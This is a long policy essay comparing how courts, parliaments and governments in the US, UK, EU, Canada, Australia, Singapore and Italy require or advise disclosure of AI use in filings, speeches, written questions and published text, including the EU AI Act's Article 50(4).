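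Suppose a lawyer in Albany has a chatbot draft a motion, then rewrites a third of it and looks up all nine cases it cites. Under the bill, she discloses the chatbot to the judge and her opponent in a sworn affidavit. Under Part 161 and the guide, she signs the motion, keeps her notes on the cases to herself, and doesn't have to tell anyone about the chatbot. If one of the cases does not exist, the judge can punish her under either system, though under the bill she has also sworn to something false.

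So apart from the extra deterrent of an oath, the bill mainly produces information about people who used AI properly, since careless users tend to be exposed by their fake cases. This is a fairly good argument for the courts' choice, but it covers only fake citations. An opponent might also want to know that a chatbot had summarised the evidence, because a slanted summary is harder to spot than a nonexistent case.

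A written record of how the lawyer checked a motion is a useful compromise. A suspicious judge can ask about the checks, and a lawyer without notes will struggle to answer. The court gets this information in the few cases where it needs it.

Part 161 applies only in New York's state courts. Federal judges there make their own rules, so lawyers who practice in both systems still have to check each federal judge's requirements.

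### England separates evidence from argument

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, set up a working group to decide whether lawyers needed rules on using AI to prepare court documents. Its interim report appeared in February 2026 and its final report in October. Both reports classify documents by how the court uses them.

The group wanted no declaration for documents that argue a case. These include statements of case, which set out each side's claims, and skeleton arguments, which summarise the legal points for the judge. The interim report proposed that it should be enough for the document to name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The final report kept that position, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

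In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council gave practical reasons for not requiring lawyers to declare AI use in documents for which they take responsibility. AI is becoming part of so many legal tools that it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it. A declaration would invite more questions and cause delay, and naming the tool might suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software. The Council cites Garfield Law, a regulated English firm whose AI platform produces simple documents, such as particulars of claim, under a human lawyer's oversight. Under the Council's approach, those documents need a responsible lawyer but no AI label, even if software wrote all the text.

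Trial witness statements are different because English rules already require them, where practicable, to be in the witness's own words. The interim report proposed that the lawyer declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. The final report would instead have the witness declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement. It would not ban any particular tool, as Carolino (2026) explains in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*. Moving the declaration to the witness is sensible because a witness may have polished a story with a chatbot before meeting the lawyer, who could then sign the interim report's declaration in good faith.

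The distinction makes sense because a judge can test an argument, whoever wrote it, by reading the cases it cites, but cannot look up what a witness remembers. Suppose a witness to a car crash would have said "he was going a fair lick, I thought", and a chatbot turns this into "the vehicle was travelling well above the speed limit". The new version sounds more certain and introduces a legal limit that the witness never mentioned. Cross-examination may recover the original wording, but by then the witness has read and signed the chatbot's version and may now remember the crash that way.

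Solicitors, who usually draft witness statements, can do the same damage. In the specialist business and property courts, a practice direction (a supplementary court rule) already tries to stop them from putting words into witnesses' mouths. The new declaration is in effect an originality rule. It would not tell the judge how a witness used AI, because a witness who let a chatbot shape the evidence could not honestly sign it.

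The group recommended that expert witnesses declare their AI use in enough detail for the court and the opposing side to test the evidence, because an expert may properly rely on AI, for instance to analyse data. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in that role. It also cites *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case in which an expert drafted his report with AI and accidentally gave the court false information. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that an English judge told experts in November 2026 to be transparent about AI use, in line with the recommendation.

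The final report makes 15 recommendations, which the committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to turn into rules. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the group rejected a general duty on lawyers to name their AI tools and a requirement for parties to ask the court's permission to use AI. The recommendations cover civil cases, so they would not have applied to the police officer who used Copilot for the mother's statement. But they would suit that case well, because the harm came from AI shaping what was presented as a person's own account.

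### Canada, New South Wales and Singapore

Under a notice issued in December 2023 and revised in May 2024, Canada's Federal Court requires lawyers and self-represented people to declare AI-generated content in any document they file that was prepared for a case, whether it is evidence or argument. The declaration must appear in the first paragraph. They need not declare AI use when the AI only suggested changes or criticised a human's text and the human then decided what to adopt. A lawyer who pastes in a chatbot's rewrite of a paragraph must therefore declare it, but one who asks for comments and rewrites the paragraph herself need not, even though the same ideas may end up on the page.

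The court has had trouble getting people to comply. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), an immigration case, a lawyer who had filed no declaration cited cases that did not exist and admitted relying on an AI research tool only after repeated directions from the court. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $100 personally, an amount unlikely to deter others. As with American rules that apply only to AI users, the court normally discovers a missing declaration through some other mistake, so careful filers who ignore the notice will probably never be caught.

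The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, makes much the same distinction as the English working group but enforces it more strictly. According to the Civil Justice Council's summary of the court's practice note, every affidavit or witness statement must state that AI was not used to generate its content. A lawyer who uses AI for written submissions must verify in the document itself that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant, which also discloses the AI use to readers. Anyone who wants to generate an exhibit with AI needs the court's permission, which is available only in exceptional cases.

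Singapore's courts allow AI and require no advance statement about its use, but a court may ask a filer to declare that any AI use complied with the courts' guide. New York's system is similar, in that judges ask only when a filing gives them a reason to.

Requiring disclosure only when a judge asks seems the better rule for legal argument, since it places almost no burden on honest filers. It is less suitable for evidence, because a judge needs a reason to ask and a polished witness statement is not one. The English and New South Wales courts therefore have good reason to want an answer from every witness.

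### What counts as using AI

A rule that requires disclosure of "AI use" has to define the term, and courts have found this difficult. Part 161 in New York defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which would cover a search engine and arguably a spelling checker. The broad definition does little harm in New York, because it only requires lawyers to check documents they already had to check. In a disclosure rule, the same definition would require a label on practically every filing, and judges would soon stop reading the labels.

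The English proposals have already drawn this objection. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could count as AI "influencing" a witness's evidence. Suppose a witness asks a chatbot what day a storm hit Leeds, is reminded that it was a Tuesday, and puts "Tuesday" in the statement. The chatbot has influenced the content, but an old newspaper or a talk with a neighbour could have done the same, and neither of those needs a declaration.

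One option is to define the duty by the result of using AI. Legal Futures quotes the working group as saying that it focused on "the result of such use", not on the tool or the use itself. Another option is to list exemptions, as Miami-Dade did for grammar corrections and routine research. Both help with easy cases, but neither settles the question of the storm in Leeds, and "influenced" is probably too broad a word to keep. The interim report's list of altering, strengthening and rephrasing was clearer, because a witness can understand what it forbids.

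Some filers, like the English prosecutor with the false citation, may not know that they used AI. Vagueness about what counts as AI use is therefore a good reason to be lenient about missing or mistaken declarations, but a weaker reason not to require them, since a brief written entirely by a chatbot clearly counts.

### Strategy and prejudice

Lawyers also worry that disclosure would reveal how they think about a case. The risk depends almost entirely on what the rule requires. Stating "I used generative AI" reveals almost nothing about strategy. Judge Arteaga's order requires filers to identify the exact passages and explain how they used the tool, which reveals more. An opponent who learns that AI drafted the section on damages may guess that it received the least attention and attack it first. Disclosing prompts would reveal the most, because a lawyer who types "our weakest point is the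 missing receipt" has written down the kind of thinking that work product protection is meant to keep private.

An opponent can infer from even a bare disclosure that a chat log may exist, and a determined opponent may ask for it. Courts can reduce the risk by stating that disclosure waives no protection, and by demanding prompts only after a serious problem, as the Tenth Circuit did in *Moore*. With those limits, the objection has little force against a rule like Palk's but considerable force against one like Arteaga's.

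Prejudice is a harder problem, because a judge who sees an AI label may read the filing more sceptically, and the lawyer's honesty may then hurt the client. The Canadian notice states that a declaration will not in itself lead the court to draw an adverse inference. That promise is worth making, but a judge cannot easily ignore a declaration that the rules put in the first paragraph. It is also unclear why the judge needs to see the label if it is never supposed to affect how they read the document.

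A judge can use an AI disclosure label to decide what to check without thinking less of the argument, much as a reader who knows a document is a translation might check an odd phrase against the original. But this depends on most filers complying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 filings contain AI-drafted text and only 50 of those 500 are labelled. Of the 950 unlabelled filings, 450, or 47%, then contain AI text. That is close to the 50% rate for all filings, so the judge learns almost nothing from a missing label, and the 50 filers who disclosed their AI use receive all the extra scrutiny.

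Wang's universal certificate would help if it led most of those 450 silent filers to answer honestly. It would also spread any prejudice across half of all filers, and judges are unlikely to stay suspicious of half the filings they read. Nobody seems to have measured how truthfully people complete such certificates, so this advantage is a guess.

### People without lawyers

Disclosure rules are hardest on people who represent themselves. A lawyer in a firm can keep a file of judges' orders and a template for each, while a tenant fighting an eviction may not know that standing orders exist. If the judge strikes out a filing because it lacks a certificate about AI use, the right to file again helps only those who understand the notice and still have time. Miami-Dade's short-lived order warned self-represented litigants to "accept the consequences of any nondisclosure", and the possible sanctions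 included dismissal and contempt.

These litigants also have the most to gain from AI. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, says that chatbots "may be the only source of advice or assistance some litigants receive", and that such litigants rarely have the skills to verify what a chatbot tells them. The working group was not asked to deal with them, and in its interim report it was undecided about whether they should have to declare AI use. A declaration might alert the court to possible errors, but litigants might ignore the requirement, and the group did not want to discourage people from using a tool that improves their access to justice. Respondents to the consultation asked for guidance anyway, and the final report recommends work on it "as a matter of urgency".

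The English judges' guidance contains a gentler method than mandatory disclosure. If a filing looks like a chatbot's work, the judge may ask about it, ask what checks the litigant has made, and explain that the litigant is responsible for the contents. Litigants can then disclose AI use in conversation, but this takes time that judges are short of. Legal Futures reports that Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, has suggested a strict page limit for self-represented litigants setting out their cases, because judges are struggling to cope with claims drafted by AI. A page limit would directly reduce the amount judges have to read, which a disclosure label would not.

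The available evidence does not suggest that AI-written claims are worse than others. The Economist reported in June 2026 that 18% of a sample of complaints, the documents that start American lawsuits, were flagged as AI-written, and that these succeeded as often as the rest. If that holds generally, a judge would be mistaken to give flagged complaints less weight, because the flag would not help predict whether a claim succeeds.

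Equal success does not show that AI made no difference. Chatbots may have helped people with good claims to present them better while encouraging others to bring hopeless ones, and the two effects could cancel out. They may also have helped people who would otherwise have written much weaker complaints to do as well as everyone else. A success rate also does not measure the burden that extra failed lawsuits put on defendants and judges, and a detector's mistakes would blur any real difference between the two groups. Still, the finding weakens the case for making self-represented people label their complaints so that judges can treat them with caution. It fits better with helping them to check their facts and citations, which matter whoever wrote the complaint.

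## What parliaments ask of their members

No legislature appears to have a binding rule that makes elected members say when AI drafted a speech. The closest is a set of guidelines that Italy's Chamber of Deputies adopted in 2026. Parliaments have mostly required disclosure only from their own staff, whereas a judge can order lawyers to disclose AI use and strike out filings that omit the statement.

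### The Inter-Parliamentary Union's guidelines

The main international recommendation comes from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of national parliaments. When the IPU (2024) launched its guidelines on AI, it urged parliaments to start with small pilot projects, keep humans in control and be transparent. Its *Ethical principles* lists advice for parliaments that use generative AI, starting with "Label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used." A checklist for managers in its *Risks and challenges for parliaments* includes "Establish rules for disclosing AI use in legislative processes", but does not suggest what the rules should contain.

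The advice on labels is clear that they should name the tool and its version number, but vague about when they are needed. Read literally, it covers both a member who has a chatbot correct ten words of her speech and one who reads out a chatbot's draft without having looked at it first, and neither label would show how much the chatbot wrote. The advice also refers to documents, and a speech may not count as one until the official reporters write it down.

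The key points for MPs that accompany the IPU's *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* are even looser. They ask for "clear communication about when and how AI is being used" but do not mention labels. A member could satisfy that by telling a local newspaper that her office uses ChatGPT, without labelling any speech or motion.

The guidelines are voluntary. Parliamentary staff and the IPU wrote them for parliaments to adapt to their own circumstances, as the IPU's *About the Guidelines* explains, and the IPU cannot penalise a parliament that ignores them. It does not seem to have revised them since publishing them in 2024. The IPU's (2025) maturity framework is a planning tool for parliamentary leaders and senior IT staff to use alongside the guidelines.

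Parliaments' use of AI has grown much faster than these efforts. In the IPU's 2024 survey, cited in Williamson's *AI in parliaments*, about 29% of parliaments used AI and 14% had internal rules about it. According to preliminary figures in the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), 88% now use it. The IPU published the full survey in November 2026 and, in a headline on its *Artificial intelligence* page, urged parliaments to put "governance before technology", which many had evidently not done.

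### Rules for staff and advice for members

| Legislature | What exists | Whom it addresses | Must members disclose AI drafting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Commons and Lords | Guidance on using AI safely | Members and their staff | No |
| European Parliament | A duty to disclose AI use, since 2024 | Parliament's staff | No, though new guidelines are in preparation |
| Canadian House of Commons | Guidelines on safe and effective use | Employees of the House | No known rule |
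| Australian Senate | A public statement on how its department uses AI | The department that serves senators | No known rule |
| Swedish Riksdag | AI tools and planned training | Members and staff | No known rule |
| US Congress | A starter kit for introducing approved AI tools | House and Senate chiefs of staff | No known rule |

The UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence guidance for Members* describes itself as "a source of advice". According to *Human First, AI Aware*, an article on w4mp, a site for MPs' staff, Parliament does not ban AI but encourages caution and holds MPs and their staff responsible for any work they produce with it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes the official record, quotes the science minister Lord Vallance telling the Lords that Parliament, not the government, is responsible for Parliament's use of AI.

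The European Parliament requires staff to disclose when they use AI for their work, but it does not require members (MEPs) to do so for speeches or amendments (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). Poland's lower house adopted binding rules on AI in November 2025, but they cover only its employees.

A parliament can give its employees instructions and dismiss those who ignore them. Its members are not employees, and their authority comes from voters, so parliamentary officials can advise them but not discipline them. This explains why parliaments treat staff and members differently, but does not justify it, because voters have more reason to want to know how an MEP wrote an amendment than how an official wrote a briefing.

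The Polish rules appear in COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, an early 2026 survey of parliaments in the European Union. Of the 36 chambers that responded, 18 listed drafting or summarising documents as a purpose of their AI tools, and seven had trained members as well as staff. The survey had no question about whether members must disclose AI use. Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, answered that it used commercial or externally developed tools, planned to train members and staff, and had no team responsible for AI. It mentioned no guidelines, although Swedish members' motions contain a good deal of undisclosed AI text.

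For Canada, Australia and the United States, the best guide is the IPU's list of guidelines that parliaments have issued. The Canadian entry covers House employees, and the Australian entry covers the Senate's department. The list has no American rule, only a starter kit that helps chiefs of staff in Congress introduce AI tools their institution has approved. The list includes Italy's code for the Chamber's secretariat but not the newer guidelines for deputies, so a missing entry is decent evidence that no rule exists, but not proof.

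### Italy's guidelines for deputies

On 30 July 2026, a committee of Italy's Chamber of Deputies began examining a 33-page draft on AI use. Under the draft, as described in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content*, deputies were to keep a human in control, keep confidential material out of public AI tools, check their sources, and disclose AI use that significantly affected material meant for circulation outside the Chamber. Whoever ordered the use of AI would remain responsible for the content.

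This threshold is more workable than the IPU's. It exempts a spelling check and clearly covers a press release that a chatbot wrote. It is less clear about a member who gives a chatbot jumbled notes and gets back an ordered speech, because people will disagree over whether the chatbot's impact was significant. A deputy could also argue that a speech in the chamber is not material for outside circulation, even though anyone can watch it.

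The draft went further than European law because it called for both verification and disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial oversight. If a deputy's assistant reviewed a chatbot's press release before sending it out, the deputy would have to disclose the use of AI under the draft but not under Article 50.

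According to Briotti's *IA alla Camera, cosa prevedono le linee guida all'utilizzo* (2026), the committee has since adopted the guidelines, which have grown to 56 pages, and the Chamber has posted them on its internal portal. Zazoom's *IA e Parlamento istruzioni per l'uso* (2026) adds that the guidelines forbid deputies to put invented quotations in parliamentary questions, enter confidential drafts into chatbots, or circulate unlabelled deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Neither account mentions a penalty. If there is none, the guidelines are firmer than the British advice but much weaker than Judge Wang's order, under which a lawyer's filing can be rejected if it lacks a certificate.

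Other parliaments in the COSAC survey had adopted or were preparing softer texts. The French Senate had adopted a charter on the ethical use of AI, and the Spanish parliament expected to approve guidelines inspired by the IPU's in February 2026. No US state legislature or city council appears to have a binding disclosure rule for its members either. There are thousands of councils, though, and one may well have passed a rule that was not reported outside its town.

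### Why court rules are hard to copy

Part of the difficulty is constitutional. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 bars courts from questioning what members say in parliamentary proceedings, and the US Constitution gives members of Congress similar protection for "any Speech or Debate". A judge fined the lawyers in *Mata* over six invented cases, but no judge could fine an MP for reading those cases out in the House of Commons.

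Privilege of this kind only keeps outsiders from interfering, so a house can still make rules for its own members and punish those who break them. The Commons already requires MPs to declare relevant financial interests when they speak in debate, and it could require them to declare their use of a chatbot too. Privilege is no argument against such a rule, though it means the house would have to enforce the rule itself.

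Disclosure of AI use would be much harder to enforce than disclosure of financial interests. A payment or a shareholding leaves records that a journalist can find, while a chatbot's draft may leave only a log on a private account. The Commons authorities could not check use of their own system either. Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025) reproduces an official answer that everyone with a parliamentary account can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat and that "No records are kept of how that tool is used." Some drafting will also move to other tools, because Copilot is designed to avoid political advocacy. Davies (2026), in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, reports that it stopped one MP from writing a newsletter. An AI detector could raise a suspicion, but a Speaker could hardly discipline a member over a flag that may be wrong one time in eight.

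Courts also have opposing lawyers who look for errors, and judges who need the cited cases to be real in order to decide. In a parliament, the chair rules on whether a speech is in order, not on whether it is true. Members hear the speech once, if they attend, and usually vote with their party regardless of what it said. Parallel Parliament (2025) records Caroline Nokes, a Deputy Speaker of the Commons, answering a point of order about clips of proceedings and AI. She urged members to follow the rules and use good judgment, and said, "Ultimately, I am not responsible for what Members post online."

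British MPs must observe the Seven Principles of Public Life, which include openness and honesty, and hiding a chatbot's authorship arguably breaches both. But the House of Commons' *The Code of Conduct* lets the official who investigates MPs act only on breaches of the rules, not on breaches of the principles in themselves. The official therefore could not investigate a complaint about hidden AI authorship unless the House adopted a rule on AI.

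The remaining pressure on members comes from parties and voters. Parties have an interest in playing down a member's AI use, as Bill Oliver's did. Voters care more, but their disapproval may discourage disclosure. *Should MPs be using AI in the House of Commons?* (Wilson, 2026) cites polling for The Economist in which British voters "strenuously disapprove" of politicians using AI to write, although they do not mind marketers, assistants or even teachers doing so. MPs therefore risk losing votes if they disclose AI use, and would probably get away with hiding it. In *Fletcher*, by contrast, the court wrote that the lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more open.

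### Calls for rules in Brussels and Cardiff

Kitson reports that Roberta Metsola, the European Parliament's president, warned MEPs at a meeting in November 2026 not to treat AI as a substitute for the legislative process. She said that they must remain personally responsible for every legislative decision. She accepted that AI can help draft amendments, but wanted Parliament to be open about its use of AI so that citizens could hold their representatives to account.

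The point about responsibility changes little on its own, because MEPs already answer for what they sign. The practical problem is that Parliament's staff have to check it. They increasingly see AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that do not exist. The secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described an MEP who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool, which legal experts needed two days to refute. The MEP probably got the advice in seconds. If every wrong answer took that long to refute, a few dozen a year would occupy a small legal team.

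The European Parliament's administration is preparing guidelines based on openness about AI use, keeping confidential documents off public platforms, and thorough checks of everything an AI system produces. Binding rules for MEPs may require a change to the Parliament's Rules of Procedure, and its Committee on Constitutional Affairs would have to consider that change first.

A sensible first step would be to require MEPs to verify the amendments they submit. Unlike speeches, amendments are reviewed by lawyers and officials before a vote, so they could send back one that cites a nonexistent law, much as a court strikes out a filing. Nobody would need to establish whether a chatbot was involved. Mistakes in amendments are also more serious than those in most speeches because an amendment can become law.

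In June 2026 the MEPs of the Irish party Fianna Fáil had a draft policy that would restrict their own use of AI in speeches and policy. The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEPs propose AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026) reports that the MEP Barry Andrews wrote it with the help of AI. This is not necessarily hypocritical, since a person can sensibly use a tool to draft limits on it. But the word "policy" would be awkward in such a rule, because the draft was itself a policy paper and the rule could cover it.

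Members of the Senedd in Wales have asked directly for disclosure. In June 2025 its presiding officer, Elin Jones, told members that she had started a private game of working out whether AI had generated the speeches she heard, and thought she might have caught one. Allen reports that in March 2026 the Labour member Hannah Blythyn called for clear declarations of AI use and warned that undeclared use could further damage public trust in the institution. Allen agrees, and suggests that each member's office publish a statement of how it uses AI.

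Blythyn's argument depends on a guess about the public. Voters who later discover hidden AI use may well feel cheated, but if they disapprove of politicians using AI at all, repeated declarations could also lower trust, at least at first. The better argument for declarations is that a parliament's presiding officer should not have to guess who wrote the speeches.

### Written questions and amendments in bulk

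AI drafting can also overload a parliament even if every text is accurate. British MPs and peers can put written questions to ministers, who must answer on the record. The Spectator Australia's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) reports that the number of questions doubled between 2024 and 2025, rising 92% for the Home Office and 101% for the housing department. It also reports that Commons clerks blamed AI. Each answer costs taxpayers £150 to £240.

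Davies, a senior Commons clerk, says the Table Office, whose clerks check questions before they go to ministers, received more than 500 a day at its busiest in the six months to April 2026. The historical average is about 300. If all 200 extra questions needed answers, they would add £30,000 to £48,000 to the cost of a peak day. The average increase was smaller, since her figure is a peak.

Nobody has measured how much of the increase in written questions came from AI. The doubling partly reflects a low starting point, because 2024 was an election year and Parliament was dissolved for about six weeks. The House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), taken on 3 June 2026 for its inquiry into written questions, contains other explanations. Many members were new in 2024 and had to compete for chances to speak. Ministers can take a long time to reply to a letter but must answer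 some written questions within days. Charlie Dewhirst, a Conservative, thought the online portal had made it much easier to submit questions than when staff had to carry paper copies to the Table Office. Members already had the portal in 2024, though, so it cannot explain the latest jump on its own.

Ben Obese-Jecty, who reportedly asks more questions than any other MP, denies using AI. He told the committee that he keeps notes on his phone under a heading for each department and pastes the questions into the portal. He has learned the wording the clerks like, and said it would take longer to teach a language model to copy it than to write the questions himself. Dewhirst did not use AI either, and doubted it would help anyone who was not "just looking to farm questions". The Liberal Democrat Edward Morello said his chief of staff writes most of his questions. An MP who delegates this way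 may not know whether a chatbot was involved, so his declaration would not be very reliable.

These witnesses were not a representative sample, and they had little reason to admit using AI to a committee investigating the strain on the system. But if Obese-Jecty is telling the truth, the clerks would have learned nothing about their heaviest user from a rule that made MPs label AI-written questions.

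The clerks have tried to deal with the volume instead. Davies describes a pilot in which developers spent several months on a tool to edit questions automatically to fit the House's rules. The work made less progress than they hoped, and the team decided to cut the number of rules as an emergency measure. The same work produced a duplicate search, which the clerks can use to stop questions that a minister has already answered. According to UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), an official answer from September, the search lists earlier questions that are at least 80% similar, and staff then decide whether the new one breaks the rules. The answer called the tool helpful but gave no error rate, although the Conservative MP Kevin Hollinrake had asked about its accuracy.

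A clerk decides whether to reject a question, and an MP can rewrite a rejected one. A Conservative source therefore overstated the tool's role when complaining to The Spectator that, after months of claims about AI writing questions, "AI has been used to stop them being asked in the first place". One advantage of the tool over disclosure is that it treats a copied question the same way whether a chatbot, a researcher or a campaign group wrote it. But it probably catches less than it should. The official answer describes it as useful for identical or nearly identical text, and a chatbot can easily word the same question in ten different ways.

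Limiting the number of questions would deal with volume more directly. Obese-Jecty said that the system accepts only 20 questions a day from each MP. With 650 MPs, that still allows 13,000 a day, far more than anyone could answer, so the limit restrains the few MPs who ask the most without controlling the total. A lower limit would reduce the total, but it would also restrict MPs who ask many questions because they read the answers.

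Amendments in bulk can do more harm, since a committee or the whole house may have to vote on each one. On 9 May 2024, the minister Sean Fraser complained in the Canadian House of Commons about 20,000 amendments to a bill on sustainable jobs and offshore energy "that I believe were generated by ChatGPT, not by somebody who actually cares" (openparliament.ca). His side wanted the bill passed, and he gave no evidence for the allegation. Long before ChatGPT, software could produce thousands of trivial amendments by changing a date or a number each time. Still, the Italian Senate listed the use of AI for procedural obstruction among its main concerns in the COSAC survey. It is right to worry, because a language model can make each amendment look different and sensible, so that officials have to read them all.

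Labelling amendments as AI-written would do little to stop parties from using them to obstruct, because obstruction is usually obvious and the obstructing party does not mind being blamed. Parliaments already have better defences, such as letting the chair group similar amendments or select which ones go to a vote. The French parliament uses AI to sort amendments.

### Members who use AI and members who refuse

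The Labour MP Mike Reader gives the fullest public defence of using AI. He made the news when a passenger behind him on a train photographed him using ChatGPT on a reply to a constituent. In PoliticsHome's *I use AI as an MP*, he writes that he receives more than 500 emails a week, from mass campaign templates to complex legal problems, and that a human always checks, edits and personalises what the tool produces. His office uses a closed system that does not feed data back into the model, and has given it his policies and "red lines" so that first drafts reflect his views. He also points out that some MPs send letters written by their staff as their own.

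Reader is open about using AI in general, but the safeguards he lists do not include telling constituents when ChatGPT drafted their replies. His case for drafting with AI is strong when the alternative is a late reply or none. It is weaker for speeches, because MPs do not have to write 500 of them a week.

Charlotte Nichols, also Labour, does not use AI. She told PoliticsHome that using it for casework was a data protection "minefield", and that having staff check everything by hand "sounds like more work, not less". She thought it might help with press releases and social media posts, and that the underlying problem was too much correspondence for too few staff. Her objections are practical, and a good enough tool could resolve most of them.

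Canadian MPs who refuse AI gave reasons that would still apply if the tools improved. Wilson reports that after The Economist published its estimate for their House, the Liberal Greg Fergus called himself "an analog man" and said that AI was no use for creative engagement in a chamber whose members are meant to discuss the country's laws and represent its people. His colleague Ben Carr avoids it to speak in his own voice. Carr called writing an entire speech with AI "somewhat problematic", but saw no harm in using it to organise ideas. The Conservative Luc Berthold uses it for research, but said that it rarely captures how he wants to express himself, because Quebecers "have a lot of emotion, and AI doesn't have any".

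Fergus's objection is the most serious because it concerns the purpose of a representative. But it applies to anything that replaces a member's own thinking, not only AI. The British Conservative Tom Tugendhat recognised this when he attacked ChatGPT speeches in 2025. DESIblitz quotes him asking whom MPs represent if they cannot make an argument without a question from the whips, who enforce party discipline, or a chatbot's version of a handout.

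Canada's parties have not turned these views into common rules. Wilson reports that the Conservatives have no specific rules on AI-written speeches and, in Sandra Cobena's words, expect everybody to use AI "responsibly". The New Democrats are preparing a policy for MPs' offices with the union that represents their parliamentary staff. The Prime Minister's Office says that neither the prime minister nor his staff use AI to generate statements or responses in the House. This is a kind of disclosure, and it is risky because a photograph of an aide's screen could contradict it.

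MPs are more willing to demand AI labels from others than from themselves. A June 2026 motion in the British House of Commons called for mandatory labelling of AI-generated content online, describing it as "straightforward, proportionate, and technically feasible". UK Parliament's *AI content labelling* (2026) lists 31 signatories. Hansard publishes every speech online, so the signatories could also label AI-generated text in their own speeches.

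## Officials, judges and members of the public who make submissions

The rules for lawyers and the advice for members of parliament leave out many people who use AI to persuade or decide. No chair oversees a prime minister's speech at a party conference, and a resident who writes to a regulator has probably never heard of any rule on AI.

### Ministers and their advisers

The public learned how Andy Burnham's team had used ChatGPT only because a stranger on a train photographed an aide at work. The passenger reportedly took the photographs on the Friday before Burnham's speech in Cardiff (AFP, *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work*, 2026). The aide was asking how to make the speech "a little more emotive", according to Lloyd's *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (2026). A Downing Street spokesperson replied that "The PM writes most of his own speeches".

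The word "most" leaves open who wrote this speech, and EconoTimes notes that the government did not name the draft's author. If Burnham wrote it, he or his staff ignored ChatGPT's editing advice. If an adviser wrote it, the speech was ghostwritten before anyone put it into ChatGPT. Either way, on the official account, none of ChatGPT's words reached the audience, so there was nothing to disclose.

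A request for more emotion contains no facts or citations to check, and people often ask the same of human speechwriters. Some listeners will still mind, because they take the feeling in a speech as evidence of what the speaker cares about, but a conference audience surely knows that politicians polish their speeches.

Under UK government guidance, staff should signpost AI-generated content. Davey identifies the aide as a special adviser, a political appointee who works for a minister and counts as a temporary civil servant. The guidance therefore arguably applies, although a party speech is not government business. The aide would not need to signpost unused advice, but probably would need to signpost a paragraph that ChatGPT had rewritten to sound more moving, though the aide might well have called that editing.

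Civil servants don't seem to follow the guidance much. In the study of British ministers' written statements, nobody disclosed any AI use, although about 15% of the 2026 statements contained at least one flagged paragraph. One likely reason is that the person who signs a statement often doesn't know how it was drafted. An official may use Copilot on two paragraphs and pass the text to a colleague, who passes it to the minister's private office. A department could require officials to tell the minister about AI use without any change to parliamentary rules. The minister could then tell Parliament, or at least read those paragraphs more carefully.

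### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act goes beyond guidance by requiring people who use AI to generate or alter certain published text to disclose this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Text published before that date needs no label, but a text that a chatbot wrote in July and a ministry published in September does. Companies whose AI systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but this extension did not cover the people who publish the text.

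The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains how to apply the duty. The guidelines do not bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but national authorities will probably follow them. A text needs a label only if it passes all five of these tests:

1. A "deployer" used the AI system. This is a person or body that uses AI under its own authority, other than for a purely personal, non-professional activity. When an official drafts with AI at work, the deployer is the ministry.
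2. The result is text, which the Commission describes as characters or numbers that people can read and interpret.
3. Somebody published it, so that a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it. Private correspondence and internal documents don't count, even when they are professional.
4. Its purpose is to inform the public, by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts, on a matter of public interest. Politics, public administration and the courts all qualify.
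5. The exemption for reviewed text does not apply.

The exemption applies only if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning the ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least a check of the facts. Correcting the spelling or quickly approving the text without engaging with its content is not enough. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find.

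None of the Commission's examples of published text is a speech or a motion. The closest example is a public safety warning that an AI system writes and an official approves before release. The warning is exempt because the civil protection agency is responsible for it. The answers below are inferences from the tests.

| AI-written text | Does it need a label? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A minister's speech, as spoken | Probably not | The audience hears it, and the duty covers text that people read |
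| The same speech on the ministry's website, after an official checked its substance | No | The ministry reviewed it and is responsible for it |
| The same speech on the website, with nobody having read it closely | Yes | There was no real human review |
| A legislator's motion that parliament publishes | Only if nobody reviewed it, and perhaps not even then | A motion gives opinions on public matters, but its main purpose is to get parliament to act |
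| An MP's emailed reply to a constituent | No | It is private correspondence |
| A resident's comment on a draft regulation | No | The resident is acting in a personal capacity |

So most officials' speeches and most motions fall under the exemption, provided somebody has checked them. In effect, Article 50(4) lets people either disclose their use of AI or check the text and take responsibility for it. A minister who does the latter need not mention the AI. This fits the accountability argument well, because that argument was most persuasive about text that nobody had understood.

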